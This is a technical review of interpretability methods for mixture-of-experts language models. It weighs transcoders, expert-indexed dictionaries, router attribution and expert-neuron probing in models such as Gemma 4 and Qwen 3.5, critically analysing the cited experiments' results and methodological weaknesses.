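A dictionary for a mixture-of-experts layer needs more latents as the number of experts grows, but it doesn't need separate latents for each combination of experts. This is because the layer adds its experts' outputs together, and a neuron computes the same $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u$ whichever other experts are selected. There are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose 8 of the 128 experts in Gemma 4, and about 410 trillion ways to choose 8 of the 256 in Qwen 3.5, too many for any dictionary to have separate latents for each. In Gemma 4, one set of latents for a neuron can serve all of the roughly 89 billion selections that include its expert.

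The other experts do affect the neuron through its expert's router weight. When an expert with a higher router score replaces one with a lower score, the denominator of $p_e$ grows and every remaining expert's weight shrinks by the same factor. The neuron's output direction stays the same, so the dictionary again needs better scaling rather than new directions.

### The jump at a routing boundary

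In a dense gated layer, a small enough change in the input always makes a small change in the output. This isn't true of an MoE layer. Suppose experts $a$ and $b$ are tied for eighth place, so that a tiny change in $x$ decides which of them runs. Because their scores are equal, either one would have the same router weight $p$, and the weights of the other seven experts are the same in both cases. As $x$ crosses the boundary, the output jumps by

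$$\Delta = p\,\big(f_b(x) - f_a(x)\big).$$

Both experts are in last place among those chosen, so $p$ is the smallest of the eight router weights.

The transcoder that Dunefsky and colleagues define is a sum of ReLUs, so its output is continuous. At the boundary it has a single value $T$, while the layer's output approaches $y_a$ from one side and $y_b$ from the other. By the triangle inequality,

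$$\|T - y_a\| + \|T - y_b\| \;\ge\; \|y_a - y_b\| = \|\Delta\|.$$

On at least one side, then, the copy is wrong by at least half the jump, however many latents it has.

The relative error from half a jump depends on how many experts run. Suppose the router gives $k$ experts equal weights, and the experts' outputs are orthogonal and all have length $L$. The layer's output then has length $L/\sqrt{k}$ and the jump has length $\sqrt{2}\,L/k$. The squared error from half a jump is $1/(2k)$ of the squared output, which is 50% for one expert, 12.5% for four and about 6% for eight. Real weights are unequal, which makes the jump smaller. With weights of 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.08, 0.07, 0.05 and 0.05, the fraction is 0.7%. A shared expert, whose output doesn't jump, usually lowers it further.

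The bound also applies only at the boundary. A continuous copy can cross the gap within a narrow strip of inputs, using two latents that read $v = (r_b - r_a)\cdot x$:

$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(v+\delta) - \mathrm{ReLU}(v-\delta)}{2\delta}.$$

This rises from 0 to 1 as $v$ goes from $-\delta$ to $\delta$. A smaller $\delta$ leaves fewer tokens inside the strip, so the jumps alone don't put a lower limit on FVU. The pair is an inefficient fix, though, because both latents stay active everywhere beyond the strip, where their outputs almost cancel. The pair also switches wherever $b$ outscores $a$, even if neither expert is near eighth place, and it writes one fixed vector while $f_b(x) - f_a(x)$ varies with the input.

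TopK and JumpReLU transcoders are themselves discontinuous, so the bound doesn't apply to them. When latents $i$ and $j$ tie for last place under TopK at value $z$, the output jumps by $z(d_j - d_i)$. This has the same form as the router's jump, but it only exchanges one fixed decoder direction for another. A swap of experts in Qwen 3.5 exchanges the contributions of 512 neurons for those of another 512. Several latents would have to switch at the same boundary to reproduce it.

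With eight experts running, these jumps are probably a smaller problem than detecting which experts were selected. A jump affects tokens near a boundary, and only through the lowest-weighted expert. A latent whose activation doesn't depend on whether its expert ran may be wrong on most of the tokens that activate it.

### The test on Qwen 3.5

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained TopK transcoders with $k = 32$ on layer 26 of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B. They began with the layer's size, which is 131,584 neurons, or 263,168 units counting each sign separately. A typical transcoder for a model this large would have about as many latents (262,144). If training worked perfectly, such a transcoder could use nearly all its latents to copy the neurons one by one, leaving little reason to train it.

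They used one transcoder with a random start and one with neuron initialisation, and counted neuron features at a threshold of 0.7.

| Starting point | Latents that are neuron features | Neurons represented |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.8% | 25.6% |
| Neuron initialisation | 30.7% | 44.0% |

Both transcoders fell far short of a full copy. The paper gives 262,144 only as a typical width, but if both transcoders had that width, random initialisation produced about 41,000 neuron features for 34,000 neurons, and neuron initialisation produced about 80,000 for 58,000. That is 1.2 to 1.4 latents per represented neuron, which means many of these neurons would have a latent for only one sign.

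The researchers note that 15.8% is high compared with dense transcoders, but most of those have many more latents per neuron, which lowers the percentage. The narrow transcoder for Llama 3.1 8B, with 2.3 latents per neuron, is a closer comparison. In the second half of that model, an average of 31.1% of the transcoder's latents are neuron features at the same threshold, about twice the figure for the randomly started MoE transcoder. Routing could account for the difference, though the two transcoders were also trained differently.

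Part of the problem seems to be that neurons in routed experts are rarely active. In the transcoder with a random start, how often a unit is active predicts whether the transcoder represents it, with an AUC of 0.79. Routing makes every neuron in a routed expert active less often. The paper's usual TopK recipe trains on about 490 million tokens. In a dense layer every neuron runs on all of them, but the average expert in Qwen 3.5 would run on only about 15 million. With neuron initialisation, the AUC falls to 0.63, possibly because training doesn't have to find a rare neuron's direction if a latent already points at it.

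With neuron initialisation, some latents kept encoders that matched a neuron, but their decoders never came to match that neuron's output direction. Expert selection may explain this. The decoder of a new latent moves towards the average missing output on the tokens that activate it. If the encoder reads only up plus gate, many of those tokens may have gone to other experts, so the neuron contributed nothing to their output. The average then contains little of the neuron's direction. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't test this explanation, but if it is right, the unmatched latents should belong mostly to neurons with a low $q$.

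Routing does not explain all of the shortfall, since the researchers point out that even their dense gated student of equal size failed to recover every neuron. The experiment shows that most neurons have no close copy in the dictionary, but the researchers report no FVU or KL for the MoE transcoders, so it is unclear how accurately the dictionary predicts the layer's output.

### The price of a wider dictionary

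A wider dictionary would have more latents to represent rare neurons and account for routing. In Qwen 3.5, $x$ has 2,048 entries, so each latent needs 4,096 weights across its encoder and decoder. *HodgeCover* (2026), a paper on compressing MoE models, lists 40 MoE layers in this model. The table is calculated from these numbers.

| Latents per neuron | Latents per layer | Weights per layer | Weights for 40 layers |
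|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 263,000 | 1.1 billion | 43 billion |
| 4 | 526,000 | 2.2 billion | 86 billion |
| 10 | 1.3 million | 5.4 billion | 216 billion |
| 25.6, as in Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3 4B | 3.4 million | 13.8 billion | 552 billion |

At four latents per neuron, the full set has about two and a half times as many weights as the 35-billion-parameter model. That ratio isn't unusual. A gated neuron has three weight vectors and a latent has two, so a transcoder with four latents per neuron has 8/3 times as many weights as the layer it copies, whether dense or MoE. Gemma Scope 2's wide transcoders for the 34 layers of Gemma 3 4B together have about 46 billion weights, more than ten times as many as the model.

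An ordinary transcoder needs much more computation per token relative to an MoE layer than to a dense one, because it has to evaluate the encoder of every latent, including those that correspond to experts that didn't run. With four latents per neuron, the encoder takes 4/3 as many multiplications as a dense layer, but about 38 times as many as the Qwen 3.5 layer, which runs only 4,608 of its neurons on each token. A dictionary indexed by expert, like the one Bistras and Johnson train, can skip most of this work because it evaluates only the latents of the selected experts.

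Training a single wide transcoder is still feasible. Shabalin and Piotrowski's million-latent transcoder for one layer of Gemma 3 4B has about 5.4 billion weights, more than the 4.3 billion needed for eight latents per neuron on one Qwen 3.5 layer. Training transcoders with two, four and eight latents per neuron on that layer would show whether the missing neurons appear as the dictionary widens, as most did in Gemma 3 4B. If they didn't appear, routing or rarity would be a more likely explanation than width.

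### Advice against transcoders for MoE models

Shabalin and Piotrowski write that for MoE models, their minimum of four latents per neuron "practically means not using transcoders at all". They don't expect a transcoder to have a meaningful advantage over a gated student unless it has overwhelmingly more latents than the layer has neurons.

This is sensible advice for anyone who wants to cover every layer of a large MoE model at the widths people usually train. But it rests on one layer of one model and on the extra resources a wider dictionary needs. It isn't evidence that a wide enough dictionary would fail. The researchers call their MoE results preliminary and say that the field needs techniques that work on these models.

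A search found no other transcoders trained on a whole MoE layer. Bistras and Johnson's transcoders predict each selected expert's output separately, and none of their designs uses a single dictionary for the summed output. The dictionaries released for MoE models tend to be sparse autoencoders. Neuronpedia's page *gpt-oss-20b* (2025) lists a set with about 131,000 latents for the residual stream, and Qwen has released an autoencoder for the hidden states of its MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B. These autoencoders avoid the routing problem, but they don't show how the experts produced their outputs.

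## Does it help to give the dictionary the router's choice?

A dictionary for an MoE layer can use the router's choice of experts directly, since the model has already computed it. In an October 2026 preprint, Bistras and Johnson give each expert its own small dictionary and use only those of the experts the router selected. On one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, this design predicted the experts' outputs better than three alternative layouts did. But the design takes the routing decision as given, so it can't explain why the router chose those experts.

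### One small dictionary per expert

The experiment uses block 15 of the model's 30. Each of the 128 routed experts gets a bank of 512 latents, for a total of 65,536. On each token, only the banks of the eight selected experts open, which makes 4,096 latents available. Each open bank keeps its four largest latents, so at most 32 are active. The bank for expert $e$ computes

$$\hat f_e = D_e\,\mathrm{TopK}_4\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(E_e\,v + b_e)\big),$$

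where $E_e$ holds the bank's encoder directions and $D_e$ its decoder directions. In the transcoder version, $v$ is the layer's input $x$ and the bank predicts the expert's output from it. In the autoencoder version, $v$ is the expert's output, which the bank reconstructs. The shared expert has no bank.

Training minimises the error in the router-weighted outputs, divided by their total variation:

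$$\frac{\sum p_e^2\,\|f_e - \hat f_e\|^2}{\sum p_e^2\,\|f_e - \bar f\|^2}.$$

Both sums run over tokens and their selected experts, and $\bar f$ is the average expert output. Because the router weights are squared, an error by an expert with a weight of 0.3 counts 36 times as much as the same error by an expert with a weight of 0.05. The reported score, explained variance, is one minus this ratio on evaluation text.

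The design removes two difficulties that a single dictionary has with routing. On every token, the transcoder uses the banks that match the router's choice, so it switches experts exactly where the layer does. Each bank's prediction can also be multiplied by the true router weight when the predictions are combined into the layer's output, so the latents don't have to approximate that weight.

Selecting the right experts seems to matter more than weighting them correctly. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment on the same model in which giving the selected experts equal weights raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 34%. Running eight random experts instead raised it by 2,436%. The banks still have to approximate the product inside each gated neuron with ReLU latents, as an ordinary transcoder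 does.

### What the three controls hold fixed

A dictionary could score well because it stores more latents, because fewer of them are available on each token, or because any division into banks helps. Bistras and Johnson therefore compare their design with three others, all of which keep up to 32 latents per token and use the same loss.

- The wide rank layout chooses a bank by the expert's place in the router's ranking, from first to eighth, and ignores which expert it is. It has the same number of stored latents and parameters as the expert-indexed design, but 16 times as many latents available per token.
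- The narrow rank layout also goes by rank, but its banks have only 512 latents. It matches the number of latents available per token and stores a sixteenth as many.
- The shuffled layout has the same 128 banks of 512 latents, but assigns experts to banks at random for each text sequence. Only the stable link between an expert and its bank is missing.

| Layout | Banks × latents | Latents available per token | Explained variance, transcoder | Explained variance, autoencoder |
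|---|---|---|---|---|
| By expert | 128 × 512 | 4,096 | 0.432 | 0.518 |
| By rank, wide | 8 × 8,192 | 65,536 | 0.347 | 0.481 |
| By rank, narrow | 8 × 512 | 4,096 | 0.371 | 0.458 |
| By expert, shuffled | 128 × 512 | 4,096 | 0.118 | 0.387 |

These are averages over three seeds after 10 million tokens of web text. At all three checkpoints, the worst seed of the expert-indexed design beat the best seed of every control. The design's smallest lead was 0.060 for the transcoder (95% interval 0.058 to 0.062) and 0.038 for the autoencoder (0.035 to 0.040). With only three seeds, the intervals mostly reflect variation between pieces of text.

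The leads are larger for the transcoder, except over the narrow rank layout, where they are about equal. One likely reason is that the output an autoencoder bank receives often identifies which expert ran. A transcoder bank in a rank layout receives only $x$, so it has to compute which of the 128 experts holds that rank, and a single hidden layer is poorly suited to such comparisons.

The shuffled transcoder is more limited because its banks have no information about which of the eight selected experts to predict, as Bistras and Johnson point out. The best any open bank can do is predict a weighted average of all eight outputs. If those outputs are orthogonal, equally long and equally weighted, the average explains only 0.125 of the variance. Unequal weights raise this ceiling, to about 0.32 for the weights 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.08, 0.07, 0.05 and 0.05. The gap of 0.313 is therefore weak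 evidence of how well the experts divide up the work, because the shuffled version would have done badly even with perfect training.

The wide rank transcoder also did worse than the narrow one, although it has 16 times as many latents and could in principle represent anything the narrow one can. It was probably undertrained or poorly tuned. All the layouts shared one learning-rate schedule, and Bistras and Johnson say the wide layout might improve with its own tuning or a longer run. The 0.060 lead over the narrow layout is therefore more reliable evidence than the 0.085 lead over the wide one, though the narrow layout stores far fewer latents.

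### How much of the gain is free?

Part of the advantage may come from the shape of the experts' weight matrices. Each expert's down projection has 704 columns, so all its outputs lie in a subspace of at most 704 dimensions, a quarter of the model's 2,816. A bank that serves one expert can put all its decoders in that subspace, while a rank bank's decoders have to cover the outputs of all 128 experts.

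A unit decoder direction chosen at random from the full space captures, on average, 1/2,816 of an output's squared length. One chosen at random from the right subspace captures 1/704, four times as much. Training moves decoders away from random directions, so the real advantage could be much smaller.

It also depends on how far the experts' subspaces overlap. If all the experts wrote into the same 704 dimensions, a rank bank could learn that subspace too. Evidence from other models is mixed:

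- *SD-MoE* (2026) reports that the dominant directions in different experts' weights are highly aligned, and traces this to structure that their inputs share.
- *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) compares the leading 128 input directions of the experts in each layer. On a scale where random subspaces would score about 0.063, the average overlap in ZAYA1-8B is 0.075 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.105 in the last.
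- *Geometric Asymmetry in MoE Specialization* (2026) finds an average similarity of almost exactly zero between the Jacobians of different experts in Qwen1.5-MoE.

The Jacobian result matters most for a transcoder because it suggests that different experts have unrelated slopes even where their inputs overlap. None of these measurements is from the Gemma layer, and Bistras and Johnson have not measured how much of their gain the subspace explains. They suggest comparing each bank with the expert's own four strongest neurons, which needs no training, but they haven't done this.

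### Width, data and speed

The dictionary has 65,536 latents for the layer's 90,112 routed neurons, or about 0.73 per neuron, so most neurons can't have a latent for each sign. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend at least four latents per neuron, which would take 2,816 per bank and 360,448 in all.

An expert-indexed dictionary could be this wide without needing an unusual amount of computation. With eight banks open, the encoder would need 4/3 as many multiplications as the routed experts that ran, compared with about 21 times as many for a single dictionary of the same size.

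Data is a bigger obstacle. If the router uses the experts evenly, each one runs on $8/128 = 1/16$ of the tokens, so a training run of 10 million tokens gives each bank only about 625,000. To give each bank the 490 million tokens that Shabalin and Piotrowski use for a dense layer, the run would need about 7.8 billion. It would have to be longer still to give that many to experts that the router selects less often.

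Dividing the latents by expert doesn't make the average latent less active. Both the expert-indexed and wide rank layouts spread 32 active latents per token over 65,536, which gives at most about 4,900 activations per latent in the whole run, compared with at least 60,000 in Shabalin and Piotrowski's usual recipe. But the division does prevent experts from sharing latents. If several experts produce similar outputs from similar inputs, each bank has to learn the pattern separately, from its own sixteenth of the data.

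The autoencoder results suggest that giving each bank less data may worsen the fit. Banks in the shuffled and narrow rank layouts each have 512 latents to cover every expert, but a shuffled bank receives a sixteenth as much data. The shuffled layout explains 0.387 of the variance and the narrow rank layout explains 0.458, though some of this gap could come from the rank information instead. The expert-indexed banks receive as little data as the shuffled ones, on average, and still do best.

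Having fewer available latents has not made training faster. The expert-indexed design evaluates a sixteenth as many encoder directions as the wide rank layout, but it used 10 to 16% more accelerator time. Bistras and Johnson suspect the overhead of sending tokens to many small matrices, among other causes, but they didn't finish profiling it.

### What the scores leave out

An explained variance of 0.432 means the transcoder misses more than half of the variation in the experts' outputs. It isn't comparable with the FVU of about 0.15 that dense transcoders reach, because it measures each expert separately and the model uses only the sum of their outputs. If the weighted errors for two experts are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, the squared errors add up to 2, but the errors cancel in the sum. If both errors are $(1, 0)$, the squared errors still add up to 2, but the squared error of the sum is 4.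 Gemma 4 then normalises the sum, which changes the scale of any remaining error.

Bistras and Johnson do not report the error in the summed output or the effect on the model's predictions, and they don't compare their design with a single dictionary trained on the summed output. A fair comparison would require training both on the same tokens with the same number of active latents, then putting each into the model and measuring KL. The expert-indexed version would still have the advantage of receiving the router's choice and weights.

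Bistras and Johnson didn't test whether people can interpret the latents, or whether changing a latent has the expected effect on the model. Their results come from one layer at one level of sparsity. They also disclose two weaknesses in their procedure, each of which could favour their design. They had used the evaluation text while developing the activation rule, and they already knew the results of the expert-indexed runs when they designed the controls.

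Keeping four latents in every open bank may also be wasteful. In a handful of attribution graphs for two Qwen MoE models, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that one or two experts accounted for most of the routed experts' influence in a layer. If this holds in Gemma 4, many of the 32 latents describe experts with little effect on the prediction. An alternative is to multiply each latent by its router weight and decoder length, then keep the 32 largest across all eight open banks. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) selects latents across open banks in a similar way, though in an autoencoder that learns its own router.

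### Dictionaries that learn their own router

Dictionaries with several banks first appeared as a way to save computation on dense models. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Switch SAE, in which a small router sends each activation vector to a single bank. The router and the banks train together, with an extra loss that encourages equal use of the banks. Most of the experiments use the residual stream of GPT-2 small, with about 820 million training tokens.

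With the same computation per token, a Switch SAE can store several times as many latents as a TopK autoencoder and reconstructs the activations better, but with the same number of latents it does slightly worse. Mudide and colleagues attribute the worse reconstruction to duplicated features. Each vector uses only one bank of latents, so a feature that occurs alongside many others has to appear in several banks. Between 5 and 10% of the Switch SAE's decoder directions had a near copy elsewhere in the dictionary, compared with almost none in a TopK autoencoder.

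At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, replacing an ordinary autoencoder with a Switch SAE of equal width lowered explained variance more for the feedforward output than for the residual stream. It fell from 0.782 to 0.733 for the feedforward output and from 0.989 to 0.987 for the residual stream.

A learned router has to divide a vector that may have no natural division. In an MoE layer, each vector that a bank copies comes from one known expert, and eight banks are active at once, so no bank has to reproduce the whole output. This could explain why dividing the latents by expert helped on Gemma 4, while dividing them at equal width hurt on GPT-2. The two results don't directly conflict, though, because all of Bistras and Johnson's controls are also divided into banks. Training a router over the same 128 banks would show whether the model's own choice is better than a learned router's or only saves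 training one. Bistras and Johnson propose this test but have not run it.

### Why did the router choose those experts?

An expert-indexed transcoder treats the router's decision as fixed, much as attribution graphs treat attention patterns. A graph built with it could show what the selected experts computed, but not why the router selected them.

The missing links are easy to write down, because a router score is a dot product with the layer's input. With the normalisation scale held constant, an earlier latent with activation $z_i$ and decoder $d_i$ contributes $z_i\,(d_i\cdot r_e)$ to the score of expert $e$. Selection depends on how that score compares with the others, so the useful quantity is the routing margin, which is the expert's score minus the $k$-th highest score among the other experts. If the router keeps the top two of four experts with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, the expert with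 score 1 has a margin of $1 - 0 = 1$, and the expert with score 0 has a margin of $0 - 1 = -1$. If expert $f$ sets the threshold, the earlier latent contributes

$$z_i\; d_i\cdot(r_e - r_f)$$

to the margin of expert $e$. The contribution depends only on weights and $z_i$ until a different expert sets the threshold.

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) use this margin to find the sparse autoencoder latents that most favour each expert. They first tested how well such latents predict routing in gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model with 64 experts per layer. For each expert, they trained a linear classifier on the latents active in the residual stream just before the layer's attention step. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted selections that are correct with the share of real selections that the classifier finds. A perfect score is 1.

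| Information used to predict the experts | gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 | OLMoE-1B-7B, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Current and previous token | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Largest entries of the residual stream | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Largest principal components | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Autoencoder latents | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Within each model, the last three rows use the same number of active values per token. The test measures how much routing information remains in a sparse description taken slightly before the router's input. It doesn't test whether routing is linear, since the router's scores are already an exact linear function of its input.

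In gpt-oss-20b, the F1 for autoencoder latents varies by layer, from 0.44 at layer 16 to 0.79 at layer 20. At layer 16, the largest entries of the residual stream do better, with an F1 of 0.56. Lasy and colleagues connect the low score there to the autoencoder's FVU, which is the highest of the five. That can't be the whole explanation, because the layer 4 autoencoder has the lowest FVU but the second-lowest F1.

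### Experts with many unrelated specialities

Lasy and colleagues find that an expert typically handles many subjects, rather than just one such as medicine or computer code, so the expert's identity does not describe all the latents in its bank. They took the 20 latents that most favoured each expert, had a language model describe them, and grouped the descriptions from the whole layer into about 50 clusters by meaning. Each expert's 20 latents fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. One expert responded both to C and C++ preprocessor directives and to spices and herbs.

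Lasy and colleagues expect an expert with a single subject to cover only one cluster, which seems too strict. In gpt-oss-20b, an expert runs on about one token in eight. If the 50 clusters were equally common, an expert that handled one broad subject might still cover about six. Random assignment would give about 16.6 clusters. The measured values lie roughly halfway between these two figures, so the experts have some theme but also handle a good deal of unrelated text.

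The paper gives two reasons why training might produce this pattern. First, features that rarely occur together can share an expert's neurons with little interference, which favors combining unrelated features in one expert. Second, the usual load-balancing loss encourages equal use of the experts within each batch. If a batch covers only a few subjects, equal use means splitting each subject among many experts. The second reason is less convincing for OLMoE, whose batches of 4 million tokens could cover many subjects.

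RouterInterp also turns the latents into written explanations. For each of 45 latents per expert, a language model takes passages where the latent is active and compares those where the expert runs with those where it doesn't. A second model uses the resulting description to predict whether the expert runs on new passages. The average F1 was 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE. Lists of each expert's most common tokens scored 0.30 and 0.34, and always predicting that the expert runs would score 0.26. In one version for gpt-oss-20b, only 47% of the predicted selections were correct, so the descriptions only roughly predict individual routing decisions.

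In an expert-indexed dictionary, each bank therefore needs latents for many unrelated kinds of text. A reader can tell from the bank's number which weights produced the output, but not what the token is about.

### What routers and experts have in common

Training gives a router some connection to what its experts compute. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, derive this from the gradients. When a token with input $x$ goes to expert $e$, the gradients for the router vector $r_e$ and for the gate and up rows of one of the expert's neurons are

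$$\nabla r_e = \gamma\,x, \qquad \nabla w_g = \delta\,x, \qquad \nabla w_u = \delta'\,x.$$

The three numbers $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\delta'$ differ, but the direction is the same. Without an extra balancing loss, a router vector gets no gradient when its expert doesn't run. So a router vector and its expert's rows are all built up from the inputs routed to that expert.

This doesn't guarantee that the router vector and the gate rows point the same way. Suppose an expert receives two orthogonal inputs of equal length, $x_1$ and $x_2$. If the router vector accumulates $x_1 + x_2$ and a gate row accumulates $x_1 - x_2$, the router vector and gate row are orthogonal even though both are built from the same inputs. Ahrac and colleagues also note that AdamW, the usual optimiser, rescales the updates and so weakens the argument.

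In their measurements of OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, selected experts with higher router scores tend to have larger gate and up values. The connection is weaker when selected experts are compared with unselected ones on the same tokens. The table shows the difference in the size of each expert's vector of gate or up values, in standard deviations.

| Model | Gate values | Up values |
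|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | +0.47 | +0.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.01 | +0.28 |

These differences are all under half a standard deviation, so unselected experts must often have gate and up values as large as those of selected experts. This is a problem for a single dictionary whose latents don't depend on the router's choice. But the measurement pools all of an expert's neurons, and individual neurons could be more closely related to the router's choice.

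The experts also use the information that the router reads. In OLMoE, Ahrac and colleagues removed the router's direction from the input of each selected expert, one layer at a time, while keeping the selection and weights unchanged. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the model's loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a typical control direction. An expert's bank in a transcoder may therefore need encoders that read the router's direction, even though the bank is already given the router's choice.

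Ahrac and colleagues argue that the load-balancing loss breaks the connection, because it sends a gradient to every router vector on every token. They trained two models with a billion parameters that differed only in the balancing method. In the three layers they measured, the average cosine similarity between router vectors was about 0.6 with the loss and 0.13 to 0.32 without it. But a component shared by all the router vectors adds the same amount to every score and leaves the selection unchanged, so similar vectors can still separate tokens well. OLMoE, which has the clearest difference between selected and unselected experts, was trained with this kind of loss, so the loss may weaken the connection rather than break it.

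A final experiment replaced the learned router with one that has no trained weights. It keeps a running average of the inputs sent to each expert and picks the experts whose averages are most similar to the current input, with a small adjustment to balance their use. Perplexity was only 2.6% higher than with the best learned router. The extra error was largest on rare tokens and on tokens where the last expert selected scored only slightly higher than the next one.

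A single direction that averages past inputs can cover a dozen unrelated specialities of the same expert. A router score adds up contributions from every feature in the input, so preprocessor directives and herbs can each raise the same expert's score without having anything else in common.

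## Are the experts' own neurons a better basis than a transcoder?

A transcoder imitates a layer using many hidden units, only a few of which are active on any token. An MoE layer already has a similar form. Yang and colleagues show that it is equivalent to one wide layer in which the neurons of unselected experts are zero. If width and sparsity make units interpretable, people could interpret the experts' neurons directly, without a transcoder.

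Small chess-playing language models give some support to this idea. Chess is a convenient test because the position on the board shows what a neuron could represent. Yang and colleagues measured the average F1 score of the best single unit for detecting each property of the position. The score was 0.53 for a dense model with 16 hidden neurons per input entry, compared with 0.45 for a sparse autoencoder trained on a narrower model, with a similar total number of parameters.

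An MoE layer is much less sparse than a transcoder. On each token, Gemma 4 runs 8.4% of the layer's neurons and Qwen 3.5 runs 3.5%, while a transcoder with 262,144 latents and an L0 of 47 uses about 0.02%. Nearly every neuron in a running expert has a nonzero activation. In one of the chess models, which ran two GELU experts with 2,048 neurons each, an average of 4,091 of the 4,096 were nonzero. Anyone who wants a short list of active units has to prune the neurons further, as researchers have done for dense models.

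### Single neurons inside an expert

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared expert neurons with dense ones in 12 models. They used 58 concepts from four categories: parts of speech, LaTeX, code and ordinary text. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half positive examples, and picked the $k$ neurons whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples. They trained a linear classifier on those neurons and measured its F1 on held-out tokens. If one neuron does nearly as well as 64, the model hasn't spread the concept over many neurons.

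They repeated this for every layer and, in MoE models, for every expert, and reported the best result for each concept. Individual expert neurons often scored close to the maximum, and the gap between MoE and dense models was largest at $k = 1$. The MoE advantage held in all four categories. OLMoE, with about one billion active parameters, also beat a dense OLMo model with seven billion, so total size alone doesn't explain the result.

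Models with sparser routing scored better. Mixtral 8x7B, which runs two of its eight experts, did worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs eight of 128, but Mixtral still beat its dense counterparts. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparser routing makes neurons less polysemantic.

But the method favours MoE models in three ways. First, it picks the best of many more probes. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts across its 48 layers, and an average expert would receive about 310 of the 5,000 tokens, which leaves about 78 for testing. Suppose every probe had a true accuracy of 80%, with independent errors. The luckiest of 6,144 would typically be right on about 95% of its test tokens. In a dense model with 36 layers and 1,250 test tokens, the luckiest would be right on about 82%. The methods section describes only a training set and a test set, so this kind of luck may have inflated the best expert's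 score. Models with sparser routing also tend to have more experts, so luck could explain part of the trend with sparsity too.

Second, each expert's probe uses only the tokens that the router sent to that expert, which may no longer be half positive. If 90% of them are positive, a classifier that always predicts positive has an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on a balanced set. The methods section mentions no rebalancing.

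Third, the filtering hides the cases a neuron misses because their tokens go to other experts. Suppose a neuron detects a concept perfectly inside its expert, but the expert receives only 30% of the tokens where the concept occurs. Over all tokens, the neuron's recall is 30% and its F1 is 0.46. Someone who wants to know where the model represents the concept would also have to find the neurons that detect it in other experts.

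Testing the chosen neurons on fresh tokens, including those sent to other experts, would address all three problems. Even then, good probing scores would be only weak evidence that a neuron represents a concept.

### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues also argue that people can treat a whole expert as one readable unit. They measured how strongly an expert acts on a token by the length of its weighted output, $p_e(x)\,\|f_e(x)\|$, because the router can select an expert whose output is almost zero. For each expert, they gave a language model the 20 passages with the strongest outputs, along with the words those outputs promoted, and had it write a one-sentence label. A second model then used the label to sort ten passages where the expert was active from ten where other experts were.

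Most labels for the experts in OLMoE, ERNIE 4.5 and Qwen3-30B-A3B had an F1 score above 0.8. Qwen3 had the highest average, with many experts above 0.9. ERNIE's scores were slightly lower and more variable. One OLMoE expert closes LaTeX brackets, and another completes rules from role-playing games.

These scores are much higher than RouterInterp's 0.49 and 0.60, but the tests differ. Always answering yes would score 0.67 on the balanced sets here and only 0.26 in RouterInterp. The labels here also come from each expert's strongest outputs. An expert can have a clear role in those and still handle a dozen unrelated kinds of text the rest of the time, as RouterInterp's clusters suggest.

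To test the labels causally, Herbst and colleagues wrote prompts in which a labelled expert should run and promote a particular word. They tested 30 OLMoE experts with 20 prompts each. In most cases the expert was among the top eight contributors to the word in its layer. This is a weak test, because OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so any selected expert that promotes the word at all is in the top eight. On prompts written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, but a random expert would be left out for 87.5% of tokens. The informative result is that the router consistently selected the experts on their own prompts, compared with the 12.5% expected by chance.

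### Rare phrases and influence in Gemma 4

Shabalin and Piotrowski's test with two-word phrases is harder for a neuron to pass by luck, because the passage that activates the neuron most has to contain the phrase. They report a match in 20.1% of cases for the routed neurons of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, compared with 0.0% for neurons in the dense Gemma 3 4B and 0.6% in the dense Qwen 3 4B.

The number of neurons could explain much of this gain. A layer of Gemma 4 has 90,112 routed neurons, or 180,224 counting each sign separately, which is 8.8 times as many as a layer of Gemma 3 4B. With more neurons, it is more likely that one specialises in a given phrase. Gemma 4 is also larger and newer, and the comparison doesn't include a dense model of similar size.

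The routed neurons still did much worse than Gemma Scope's latents on Gemma 3 4B, which matched 75.6% of phrases. Gemma Scope has about 1.5 times as many latents per layer (262,144) as there are sign-split routed neurons, but its match rate was 3.8 times as high, so width alone probably doesn't explain the gap. But the routed neurons did nearly as well as the best transcoder for Qwen 3 4B, which matched 21.7%.

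To find out which experts matter for a prediction, Shabalin and Piotrowski built neuron attribution graphs for 23 short prompts and added up the influence of each expert's neurons. They summarised the results with the Gini index, which is 0 if every expert has equal influence and close to 1 if very few have nearly all of it. Within a layer, the index averaged 0.92. Spreading each neuron's influence evenly over the eight experts active on its token lowered it to 0.62. If $m$ of 128 experts had equal influence and the others had none, the index would be $1 - m/128$, so 0.92 would correspond to about ten experts and 0.62 to about 49.

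Among the routed experts, the top two together held more than half of the influence. This would make a circuit easier to read, since a person could focus on the neurons of one or two experts. But in most layers the routed experts together had no more influence than the shared expert, and in the last five layers pruning removed all of the routed experts' neurons from the graphs.

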